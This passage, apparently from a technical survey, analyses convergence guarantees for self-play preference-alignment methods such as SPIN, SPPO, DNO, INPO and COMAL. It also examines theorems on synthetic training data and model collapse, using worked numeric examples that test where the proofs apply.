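The method that follows from this reward is called SPIF. Up to a further penalty on large changes, its loss is

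$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\beta h_\theta(y) - \tfrac1c\big]^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\beta h_\theta(y') + \tfrac1c\big]^2$$

SPIF pushes the reward of each demonstration toward $1/c$ and the reward of each model response toward $-1/c$. Because these targets are finite, the loss penalizes a demonstration's reward for being too high as well as too low. This directly addresses a problem with the logistic loss, which keeps widening the gap between the two rewards when each prompt has one demonstration. If the model's distribution matches the demonstrations', the two targets pull equally on every response, so the expected loss is lowest when the policy does not change.

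SPIF's convergence still depends on the step size. Near $p_{\text{data}}$, and without the further penalty, an exact SPIF update multiplies the error by about $1 - \frac{1}{2c\beta}$. By the same reasoning as for SPIN, it converges there only if $c\beta$ is greater than 1/4. Li and colleagues do not derive this condition. Theorem 4.4 does not apply directly to the practical loss, because it assumes that the true reward satisfies the limit on rewards and enforces that limit as a hard constraint, whereas SPIF uses a penalty.

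Even under ideal conditions, a policy that imitates $p_{\text{data}}$ cannot improve on it indefinitely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits performance, and Li and colleagues conclude the same about self-play more broadly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound applies only to the average of the policies from all iterations, but their algorithm, like SPIN, returns the last policy.

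## Proofs that self-play finds an unbeatable policy

The preference game has a more ambitious goal than imitating demonstrations, which is to find an equilibrium policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The proofs for SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) cover the average of all the policies from training, but not the latest policy, which can move further from the equilibrium in every iteration. Newer methods have guarantees for the last policy, but under conditions that are hard to meet with a language model.

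### Why cyclic preferences call for a game

For a given prompt, let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to $y'$, with 1/2 for identical responses. $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the average of this probability over opposing responses drawn from $\pi$, and $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the payoff in the game, averages over both policies' responses. The duality gap of a policy $\hat\pi$ is

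$$\mathrm{gap}(\hat\pi) = 2\Big[\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \hat\pi) - \tfrac12\Big]$$

A gap of 0.1 means that the strongest rival wins 55% of the time.

No set of scores can represent a cycle such as the three annotators' preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, because it would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Such cycles can arise even when each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of the population scores A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3, and the other 40% scores them at 5, 3 and 1. Overall, A beats B 51.4% of the time, B beats C 51.4% of the time, and C beats A 53.6% of the time. Each response loses to another, so the equilibrium has to mix them. The mix is 21.7% A, 56.6% B and 21.7% C, with the most weight on B, which both groups rank second.

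A single score can also misrepresent preferences that contain no cycle. If the two groups are equally large, A beats B 57.5% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, A would then beat C 64.7% of the time, but it actually does so 55.1% of the time.

### The update behind SPPO and DNO

The current policy $\pi_t$ plays against itself, and the next policy maximizes its win rate against $\pi_t$ minus a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$. As in the derivation of DPO, the solution has a simple form:

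$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{Z_t}$$

The constant $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The step size $\eta$ is the reciprocal of the regularization strength, so a large $\eta$ allows a large change. This rule is the multiplicative weights update from game theory. Swamy and colleagues (2024) arrived at it independently of SPPO in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which presents a method called SPO.

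SPPO and DNO turn the rule into a training loss in different ways. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

SPPO fits this equation to each response separately with a squared-error loss. DNO, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the equations for two responses, which cancels $\log Z_t$. It then uses a cross-entropy loss to match the difference in log-ratios to the difference in win rates.

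Averaging the equation above over $\pi_{t+1}$ and over $\pi_t$, then subtracting, shows why an exact update never loses to its predecessor:

$$\eta\big[P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \| \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \| \pi_{t+1}) \geq 0$$

Beating the previous policy is much weaker than approaching the equilibrium, as the rock-paper-scissors example below shows.

### Why the average policy approaches the equilibrium

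Wu and colleagues base their convergence theorem for SPPO on Freund and Schapire's 1999 analysis of repeated games. The argument is about regret, meaning how much better some fixed rival would have done than the policies actually played. A short version starts by averaging the logarithmic equation over the responses of an arbitrary rival $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{t+1}) = \eta\, P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

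Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and their average under $\pi_t$ is 1/2 because a policy ties with itself. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then gives $\log Z_t \leq \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. So whenever the rival beats $\pi_t$ by more than $\eta/8$, the next policy is closer to the rival. Summing over $T$ iterations cancels all the KL terms except the first and last:

$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

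Here $\bar\pi$ is the uniform mixture of all $T$ policies, and $D$ is the largest possible value of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_1)$. With the best choice of $\eta$, $\sqrt{8D/T}$, the duality gap of $\bar\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{2D/T}$. This is the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in the theorem of Wu and colleagues, who assume realizability so that every update is exact.

For a language model, $D$ is large because it is at least the negative log-probability of any single response under the initial policy. A 200-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $e^{-139}$, so $D$ is at least 139. The bound then stays above 1, the largest possible gap, for the first 277 iterations. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 28,000 iterations, while SPPO's language model runs had three.

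### Why the last policy can move away

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. If training starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with $\eta = 1$, A's win rate is 0.55, with 0.25 from ties with itself and 0.3 from beating B. B's win rate is 0.35 and C's is 0.60. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^{0.55}$, $e^{0.35}$ and $e^{0.60}$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about (0.523, 0.257, 0.220).

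The new policy beats the old one 51% of the time, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy has risen from 0.070 to 0.075, and it rises to 0.080 after the next update. A rival that always answers C beats the initial policy 60% of the time and the next one 63%, so the policy has also become easier to exploit. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see steady improvement.

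A smaller step size does not solve the problem. The uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every policy in this game, so by the KL equation above, its distance from $\pi_t$ grows by $\log Z_t - \eta/2$ at each step. This amount is positive for any $\eta > 0$ unless all three responses have the same win rate. With small steps, the policy circles the equilibrium and drifts outward slowly, while its average over time approaches the equilibrium.

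The last policy does converge if a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences and one response has the highest score. That response then has the highest win rate against every policy, and its probability rises in each iteration. Divergence therefore arises from cyclic preferences, which are also the reason for framing the problem as a game.

### Adding a reference policy

One remedy is to penalize both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy. The payoff of the regularized game is

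$$J_\tau(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its equilibrium $\pi_\tau$ satisfies

$$\pi_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_\tau)/\tau\big)$$

The penalty can make the policy converge instead of circling, but it also changes the equilibrium to which the policy converges. Suppose that A always beats B and the reference policy chooses each answer half the time. With $\tau = 1$, the regularized equilibrium chooses A only 62% of the time, and a rival that always answers A beats it 69% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, these figures are 99.3% and 50.3%.

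Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed along with the preference game, converges to a regularized equilibrium in the last iterate. Its policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy. Sampling whole responses from that mixture is intractable, so the practical version uses an approximation that the proof does not cover. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) needs only samples from the current policy and the judge's binary choices. For the exact version of its update, Liu and colleagues prove that each iteration multiplies the KL divergence to the regularized equilibrium by at most $1 - \eta\tau/2$ if $\eta \leq \tau/(\tau^2 + 0.5)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and the largest permitted step, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per iteration.

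*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of the developer's choice to the SPPO loss. The last iterate provably converges to the matching regularized equilibrium if the penalty is sufficiently curved and $\eta \leq \tau$. With the usual KL penalty between successive policies, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is curved enough. The reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$ is not always curved enough, but the sum of the two is.

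### Reaching the original equilibrium through a sequence of games

MPO (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Magnetic Preference Optimization*) and COMAL use regularization but still aim for the equilibrium of the original game, which regularization would otherwise shift. They solve one regularized game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeat. If the reference is already an equilibrium of the original game, the penalty no longer pulls the policy away from it.

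The formula for $\pi_\tau$ looks like the multiplicative update with $\eta = 1/\tau$, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. In the three-response example, one regularized game with $\tau = 1$ moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.511, 0.262, 0.228), and the KL divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.066. With $\tau = 0.1$, the policy reaches (0.375, 0.277, 0.347) and the divergence falls to 0.008. One multiplicative update with the corresponding step size, $\eta = 10$, raises the divergence to 0.43.

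The proof that this works in general is short. If $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the original game, then averaging the logarithm of the formula for $\pi_\tau$ over $\pi^*$ and over $\pi_\tau$, and subtracting, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\tau}\big[P(\pi^* \succ \pi_\tau) - \tfrac12\big]$$

Neither term on the right is negative, because $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any policy. Each game therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, whatever the value of $\tau$. A small $\tau$ allows more progress per game but makes each game slower to solve.

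To show that the policies reach an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This assumption, which they call mild, is demanding for a language model, because every response must then win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. A language model gives some small probability to gibberish that loses to every other response, and such gibberish can't win half the time. When the assumption fails, the KL inequality above still holds, so the method may well converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

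Liu and colleagues also prove convergence when each game is solved only approximately, but the permitted error is tiny. In the three-response example, their constants allow a KL error of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ in the first game, and less in later ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, their convergence rate guarantees this accuracy after about 4,300 inner iterations, whereas their language model runs used six per game.

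Wang and colleagues prove a linear rate of convergence within each regularized game, but only eventual convergence across the sequence of games. Since a developer cannot easily tell when a game has reached its equilibrium, MPO replaces the reference after a fixed number of iterations. Liu and colleagues say that the MPO theorems require exact solutions, but the published MPO paper also refers to a theorem for approximate ones.

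### Forecasting and averaging

Other methods change the update itself. EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step, measures win rates there, and uses them to make the actual update. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, proposes ONPO, which avoids the extra measurement by using the previous iteration's win rates as a forecast. Both are meant to respond to the opponent's next policy, much as the regularized game does.

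Zhang and colleagues state that the duality gap of ONPO's average policy is at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$. That bound cannot be right for large $D$. Suppose response A always beats response B, but the initial policy gives A a probability of $e^{-100}$, so $D = 100$. With the theorem's step size of 1/2, the log-odds of A rise by 0.25 per iteration. After 200 iterations they are still about $-50$, so a policy that always answers A beats the average policy almost every time, and the gap is about 1 instead of at most 0.2. A bound proportional to $D$ instead of $\sqrt{D}$, with the same $1/T$ dependence, would be consistent with this case.

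ONPO's last iterate also converges at a linear rate if the equilibrium is unique, but the constant in the rate depends on the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound showing that the last iterate of this type of algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly.

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by having each player play the running average of its policies. The underlying method still needs win rates against the opponent's latest policy, but the player now observes win rates against the opponent's average. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover the ones it needs by multiplying the observed win rates by $t$ and subtracting the sum of those recovered in the previous $t-1$ iterations. The last policy of the new procedure is then exactly the average policy of the old one, so the old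 guarantee applies to it. With the forecasting update, the rate is $\log d / T$, where $d$ is the number of possible responses.

Averaging policies is easy when they are tables of probabilities, but averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their response distributions. The developer must therefore still deploy a mixture or train a new network to imitate it. The recovery step also multiplies any error in the observed win rates by $t$.

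The table compares the guarantees. "Average" and "last" refer to the policies they cover.

| Method | Target game | Policy | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last | Sublinear | Exact sampling from the mixture |
| SPO | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Low-regret updates |
| SPPO | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Realizability, exact minimization |
| DNO | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ for exact updates | Realizability, coverage |
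| INPO | Regularized | Average and last | $1/\sqrt{T}$ (average), linear (last) | Bounded log-ratios (average), small steps (last) |
| RSPO | Regularized | Last | Linear | Sufficiently curved penalty, small steps |
| EGPO | Both | Last | Linear (regularized), polynomial (original) | Small errors in each update |
| MPO | Original, by a sequence | Last | Linear within each game, none stated overall | Nearly solved games |
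| COMAL | Original, by a sequence | Last | Linear within each game, eventual overall | Equilibrium that uses every response |
| ONPO | Original | Average and last | $1/T$ (average), linear (last) | Unique equilibrium for the last policy |
| Average-to-last reduction | Original | Last | $\log d/T$ | Exact averaging and win rates |

### From the exact update to the training loss

SPPO's practical loss differs from its theorem in the normalizing constant. Estimating $\log Z_t$ takes extra samples, so Wu and colleagues replace it with $\eta/2$. Their appendix derives this value for completely disordered preferences, where one response in each pair always beats the other and a coin toss determines which. If the responses have a strict order, the value is $\log((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$. With $\eta = 1$, that is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that $\eta/2$ gives. Their experiments set $\eta$ to 1,000, where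 the strict order gives 993 and the approximation gives 500. The error would cancel in DNO's pairwise loss, but it remains in SPPO's because SPPO fits each response separately.

At this step size, some training targets are impossible. A response with an estimated win rate of 80% gets a target log-ratio of $1{,}000 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 300$. The 200-token response from before, which has a probability of $e^{-139}$, would then need a new probability of $e^{161}$. The win-rate estimates are also noisy, and an error of 0.1 shifts the target by 100. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an estimate accurate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries to the judge, while SPPO compares each response with five samples.

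The regret bound is also uninformative at $\eta = 1{,}000$, because its second term, $\eta/8$, is 125 and no win rate can exceed 1/2 by more than 1/2. Incomplete training on such targets can still improve a model, but this improvement does not follow from the theorem.

COMAL's runs have a similar mismatch. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500 in the first game and 10 in the next two, with $\eta\tau$ fixed at 1/3. Their linear convergence rate requires $\eta$ to be at most about 0.0013 in the first game and 0.067 in the next two.

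DNO's theory bounds how far a policy trained on finite samples is from the exact update, assuming that the policy class contains that update. The bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it increases with the concentrability coefficient, the measure of coverage that Tsai and colleagues describe. If the exact update favours a response that the sampling policy gives once in a million attempts, 20,000 samples will usually not include it.

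The practical version of DNO also uses a different loss. In theory, the label for a pair is $\sigma$ of the difference in win rates, so it is at most $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss on the pair has a minimum at a finite gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that the practical version treats the winner as certain, which makes it iterative DPO. The label is then 1 and the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, the same problem that SPIN has with one demonstration per prompt.

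### When training must discover the preferences

Most of these proofs treat the preference probabilities as known and address only how fast an algorithm can compute the equilibrium. In practice, the model learns about preferences only by generating responses for the judge to compare. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning this way can be extremely slow.

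They construct a game in which INPO, with $n$ samples per iteration, keeps a duality gap above a fixed constant with probability at least $1 - \delta$ as long as

$$4n(T+1) \leq \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is the regularization strength, written $\tau$ above. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this covers any run with fewer than about 900 million samples.

Such a failure can arise with just two possible responses, A and B. Suppose that A always beats B, but the reference policy gives A a probability of $e^{-25}$, or about one in 72 billion. With $\beta = 0.01$, the regularized equilibrium raises the log-odds of A by 50, from $-25$ to $+25$, so the equilibrium policy almost always answers A. A model that samples from its own policy would probably never generate A, so it could not learn that the judge prefers A. Weak regularization makes the problem worse because it allows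 the equilibrium to depend on responses that are very rare at the start.

Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, an algorithm that adds a second policy, the explorer. The explorer generates responses on which the current policy could still disagree strongly with some alternative, given the comparisons so far. The main policy's loss also rewards the likelihood of its own recent samples, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. ENPO's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, without the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

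The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains almost all the exact updates, and the number of samples per iteration grows as $t^3$. Finding the explorer requires searching over all pairs of policies in the set, which is not feasible for a language model. DENPO, the version that Nan and colleagues test on a language model, uses a substitute that takes less compute, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

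### Regularization in a reward-based method

Convergence can also be hard to prove when a single reward does explain the preferences. The reward model depends on the responses in its training data, and the policy that produces those responses changes as it learns from the reward. The SAIL algorithm reduces this two-level problem to a single objective. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that SAIL lacked a convergence guarantee because its objective is not necessarily strongly concave. A strongly concave function curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so gradient ascent cannot stall before it reaches the maximum.

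Their version, SAIL-RevKL, adds a reverse KL penalty. They prove that within a bounded region of parameters, the new objective $F$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which in its standard form is

$$\tfrac12 \|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 \geq \mu\,\big(F^* - F(\theta)\big)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, where $F^*$ is the maximum. The gradient can then be zero only at the maximum. For a smooth objective with exact gradients, each suitably small step also removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall. The condition is weaker than strong concavity and allows several parameter settings to be equally good. As in the regularized game, the maximum belongs to the penalized objective and can differ from that of the original.

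SAIL-RevKL outperformed SAIL on control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on language model alignment tasks. These results support adding the penalty, but they do not show whether the condition holds in a large network or whether the parameters stay in the bounded region.

### Is the equilibrium a good target?

An equilibrium policy is hard to exploit and can favour a compromise, as in the example of the two groups. But if a majority prefers one response to every other, the equilibrium always gives that response, which can be a weakness. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium answers A every time, and the minority's preference has no effect on the output. If the judge understates support for A by two percentage points, the equilibrium switches entirely to B. Regularization makes this switch more gradual. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an even reference policy, the regularized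 equilibrium answers A 52.5% of the time when 51% of people prefer it.

A developer might prefer a policy whose responses reflect how preferences are distributed in the population. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi et al., 2025) proves that no payoff based on a smooth, learnable transformation of pairwise preferences, whether raw win rates or something else, guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium that matches a given target policy, even if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

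Pásztor and colleagues (2025) instead use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a response and a follower sees it before answering. With the 60/40 population, a leader that answers A would win only 46.4% of the time against the best reply, C. A leader that answers B or C wins 48.6% of the time against the best reply (A to B, and B to C), so it can choose either one without randomizing. A user who asks for a second answer would then get one that a small majority prefers to the first.

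## Proofs about synthetic instructions and repeated training on model output

The proofs for SPIN and the preference game take the prompts as given. A model that writes its own instructions can answer all of them perfectly and still learn little about the requests users make. Repeated rounds add another risk because each model inherits the sampling errors of the previous one. Some theorems for this setting show that the policy stays near $p_{\text{data}}$, while others show that it converges to whichever response a filter, or the model itself, scores highest.

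### Query shift and response error in a single round

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of users' requests and $\hat\rho$ the distribution of synthetic instructions. Ideal training pairs have the distribution $\rho(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(y|x)$, and synthetic pairs have the distribution $\hat\rho(x)\,\pi(y|x)$. The logarithm of the ratio between these products is a sum of two logarithms, so the KL divergence splits in two:

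$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\, p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \hat\rho\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \hat\rho) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

The first term is the query shift, and the second is the expected divergence of the responses. The second term averages over real requests, so checking answers to synthetic instructions does not measure it.

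Suppose that 60% of users' requests concern writing, 30% coding and 10% medicine, while the shares among synthetic instructions are 69%, 30% and 1%. Within each topic, users' requests and synthetic instructions have the same distribution. The query shift is then 0.146, even if every response is perfect. If the synthetic set contains no medical instructions, the query shift is infinite.

The practical harm depends on how well the model generalizes to requests unlike those in the synthetic set. Suppose the set contains only writing and coding instructions, and the trained model errs on 5% of writing and coding requests but 60% of medical ones. If 10% of users' requests are medical and the rest are writing or coding, users see an error rate of 10.5%, while a test on synthetic instructions shows 5%.

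*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) proves this decomposition for a method in which a model regenerates a substitute for its own undisclosed safety training data. The paper calls the query shift "minimal", but its evidence is a similarity score of 0.455 on a scale where 1 means identical. That is higher than the average of 0.293 for the public safety datasets it compares, but it does not show that the KL divergence is small. The method also filters out the queries with the highest and lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the original data contain such queries, the query shift is infinite.

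The identity also assumes that the responses come from the model itself. In practice, Fang and colleagues replace unsafe responses with refusals, a step that the decomposition leaves out. Much of the benefit came from this step. For Llama 3, it cut the average rate of harmful responses to 0.58%, compared with 4.99% when they only removed the unsafe examples.

A second theorem in *GR-SAP* bounds the loss of safety when a developer mixes a share $r$ of synthetic safety data into later fine-tuning. One term of the bound is proportional to $(1-r)/r$, which falls from 9 to 2.3 as $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. But when Llama 3 was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, its rate of harmful responses on one safety test rose from 0.86% at $r = 0.1$ to 8.07% at $r = 0.3$. This does not refute the theorem, because an upper bound can fall while the true value rises, but the theorem is not a reliable guide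 to choosing $r$.

### The reverse-bottleneck bound

Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, bound the difference between a model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training set. Let $P$ be the distribution of real task data, $P_M$ the generator's overall output distribution, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the distribution of the synthetic data. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $C$, then

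$$\big|R_P - \hat R\big| \;\leq\; C\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P_M) + \mathrm{TV}(P_M, P_{\text{gen}})\big] + \big|R_{P_{\text{gen}}} - \hat R\big|$$

$R$ is the expected loss under a distribution, $\hat R$ is the average training loss, and TV is the total variation distance. In the medical example, the TV distance between real and synthetic data is 0.1, so the error rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The actual difference is 5.5 points.

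Gan and Liu, however, measure that distance by way of $P_M$, which can make the bound useless. If a generator writes about 100 topics equally often, and a prompt restricts it to the one topic the task needs, the synthetic data match the real data perfectly, but both distances in the bound are 0.99. Their sum is 1.98, although two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

For the last term, which concerns the finite size of the training set, Gan and Liu derive a bound on its expected value:

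$$\eta^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big[-\Delta I + B + H(e_M) + \delta\big]}$$

Here $n$ is the number of synthetic examples, $L$ is the number of layers, $\eta$ describes how strongly each layer compresses information, and $\sigma$ limits how much the loss varies. The information gain $\Delta I$ is the information the generator adds beyond the prompt. It is called a "reverse bottleneck" because an ordinary network compresses its input. $B$ measures how much the trained parameters retain about the prompt and the generator's contribution, $H(e_M)$ is the entropy of that contribution, and $\delta$ covers the effects of prompting and curation.

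Gan and Liu's definitions do not by themselves support their conclusion that a larger information gain improves generalization. They write the generator's output as $h(e_p) + g(e_M)$, a part from the prompt plus a part from the model. The information gain $\Delta I$ is the entropy of the output once the prompt's part is known. For discrete data such as text, this equals the remaining entropy of $g(e_M)$, which cannot exceed $H(e_M)$. So $-\Delta I + H(e_M)$ is never negative, and a generator that contributes more information tends to raise both $\Delta I$ and $H(e_M)$. If the two parts of the output are independent and $g$ loses no information, the terms cancel. False statements can also add to the entropy that is measured as information gain.

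A developer knows $n$ and $L$ and can measure the training loss, but the other quantities are much harder to obtain. $B$ requires the mutual information between the data and billions of parameters, and Gan and Liu say that $\eta$ is difficult to quantify. A held-out sample of real requests gives a more direct estimate of the error that matters. Gan and Liu also prove an upper limit on a measure of how much synthetic data improves on real data alone, but this does not guarantee any improvement. They tested their analysis on mixtures of Gaussians, not on language models.

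### Why replacing the data loses variety

Errors can build up over repeated rounds even if each model fits its training data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), whose work made model collapse widely known, analysed this in Gaussian models. In the simplest, one-dimensional case, each generation draws $n$ samples from the current Gaussian and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. No real data enters after the first generation.

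With the usual unbiased estimate, each new variance equals the old one multiplied by a random factor whose average is 1. The variance nevertheless shrinks in a typical run, because gains and losses multiply: a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves only 96%. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/(n-1)$, so after $t$ generations the typical variance is

$$v_t \approx v_0\, e^{-t/(n-1)}$$

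With $n = 100$ samples per generation, the typical variance is 36% of the original after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500. The mean's expected squared error after $t$ generations is $t\,v_0/n$, where $v_0$ is the original variance, so after 100 generations the mean is typically one original standard deviation from its true value.

Rare responses can disappear much faster than these numbers might suggest, even in a run of three generations with many samples. If a kind of response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each generation uses 10,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that the first generation's samples don't include it. A model that reproduces the observed frequencies will then never produce it again. After three generations, the chance that it has vanished is 63%. These figures are a worst case that assumes exact fitting, since a neural network may still give some probability to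 responses that are missing from its training set.

### Keeping the earlier data

Collapse in the Gaussian example depends on discarding the old samples. Suppose instead that each generation adds $n$ new samples and fits the mean to all the data so far, with the variance held fixed at $v$. At generation $i$, the new samples make up $1/i$ of the data. They centre on the previous estimate, so they shift it by only $1/i$ of their own sampling error. The expected squared error is therefore

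$$\frac{v}{n}\Big(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{i^2}\Big) \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{v}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{v}{n}$$

In an intermediate case, generation $i$ discards the old data but draws $i \times n$ synthetic samples. The terms are $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, so their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the expected squared error in units of $v/n$.

| Generations | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
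|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, establish the same pattern for linear regression. Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that test error grows linearly with the number of generations when new data replace old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that the error stays below a fixed bound when data accumulate. They assume Gaussian inputs and noise, a true relationship that is linear, and at least as many examples per generation as input dimensions.

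Accumulation keeps the error bounded but does not reduce it, because the synthetic samples add no new information about the true mean. After 100 generations, the error is 63% higher than after fitting the original $n$ samples alone. If the other 99 batches had been real data, it would have fallen to 1% of the original error.

### Mixing in a fixed share of real data

In the accumulation scheme, the real share of the data falls toward zero. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which that share stays constant, with $\nu$ synthetic examples for every real one. In the Gaussian example with unlimited samples, the next mean is a weighted average of the true mean and the current one. Each round multiplies the error in the mean by $\nu/(1+\nu)$, which is 0.5 for equal shares and 0.9 for nine synthetic examples per real one.

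Bertrand and colleagues proved that the loop is stable for sufficiently small $\nu$, but their proof requires $\nu < 1/2$, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the total. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, relax this limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between $p_{\text{data}}$ and the best model in the class, $\alpha$ the curvature of the likelihood at that model, and $\ell$ a bound on how fast the curvature changes from one output to another. If $\varepsilon\ell < \alpha$ and training starts close enough to the best model, each round multiplies the error by about

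$$\frac{\nu(\alpha + \varepsilon \ell)}{\alpha + \nu(\alpha - \varepsilon \ell)}$$

This factor is below 1 exactly when $\nu < \alpha/(2\varepsilon \ell)$, which is the theorem's condition. If the model class contains $p_{\text{data}}$, then $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor is $\nu/(1+\nu)$ as in the Gaussian case, and any constant share of real data is enough. If $\varepsilon\ell$ is a quarter of $\alpha$, the theorem guarantees convergence only with fewer than two synthetic examples per real one.

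The theorem assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse in the Gaussian example. In that example, adding fresh real samples in every round keeps this error bounded too. For a given total sample size, the error settles at 1.33 times that of a single fit when there are equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, and at 5.3 times when there are nine synthetic samples per real one.

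### What happens when people select the outputs

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Ferbach and colleagues model selection as a choice among $K$ outputs, as when an image generator shows four pictures and the user picks one. The probability of choosing output $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is a reward that represents the user's taste. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

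$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}$$

The second formula solves the penalized objective behind DPO, with $\beta = 1/t$. Each round of selection therefore weakens the regularization toward the initial model, even though nobody computes a reward during training.

If responses A and B each start with a 50% share and A's reward is one point higher, A's share rises to 62%, 72% and then 82% over three rounds when people choose between two outputs at a time. When they choose among a very large number of outputs $K$, it rises to 73%, 88% and then 95%.

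Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ increases in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement can stop only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. The policy converges to the initial policy restricted to the highest-reward outputs, which keep their original relative probabilities. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a model that can represent any distribution, a reward that never changes, and an initial model that gives the best outputs some probability.

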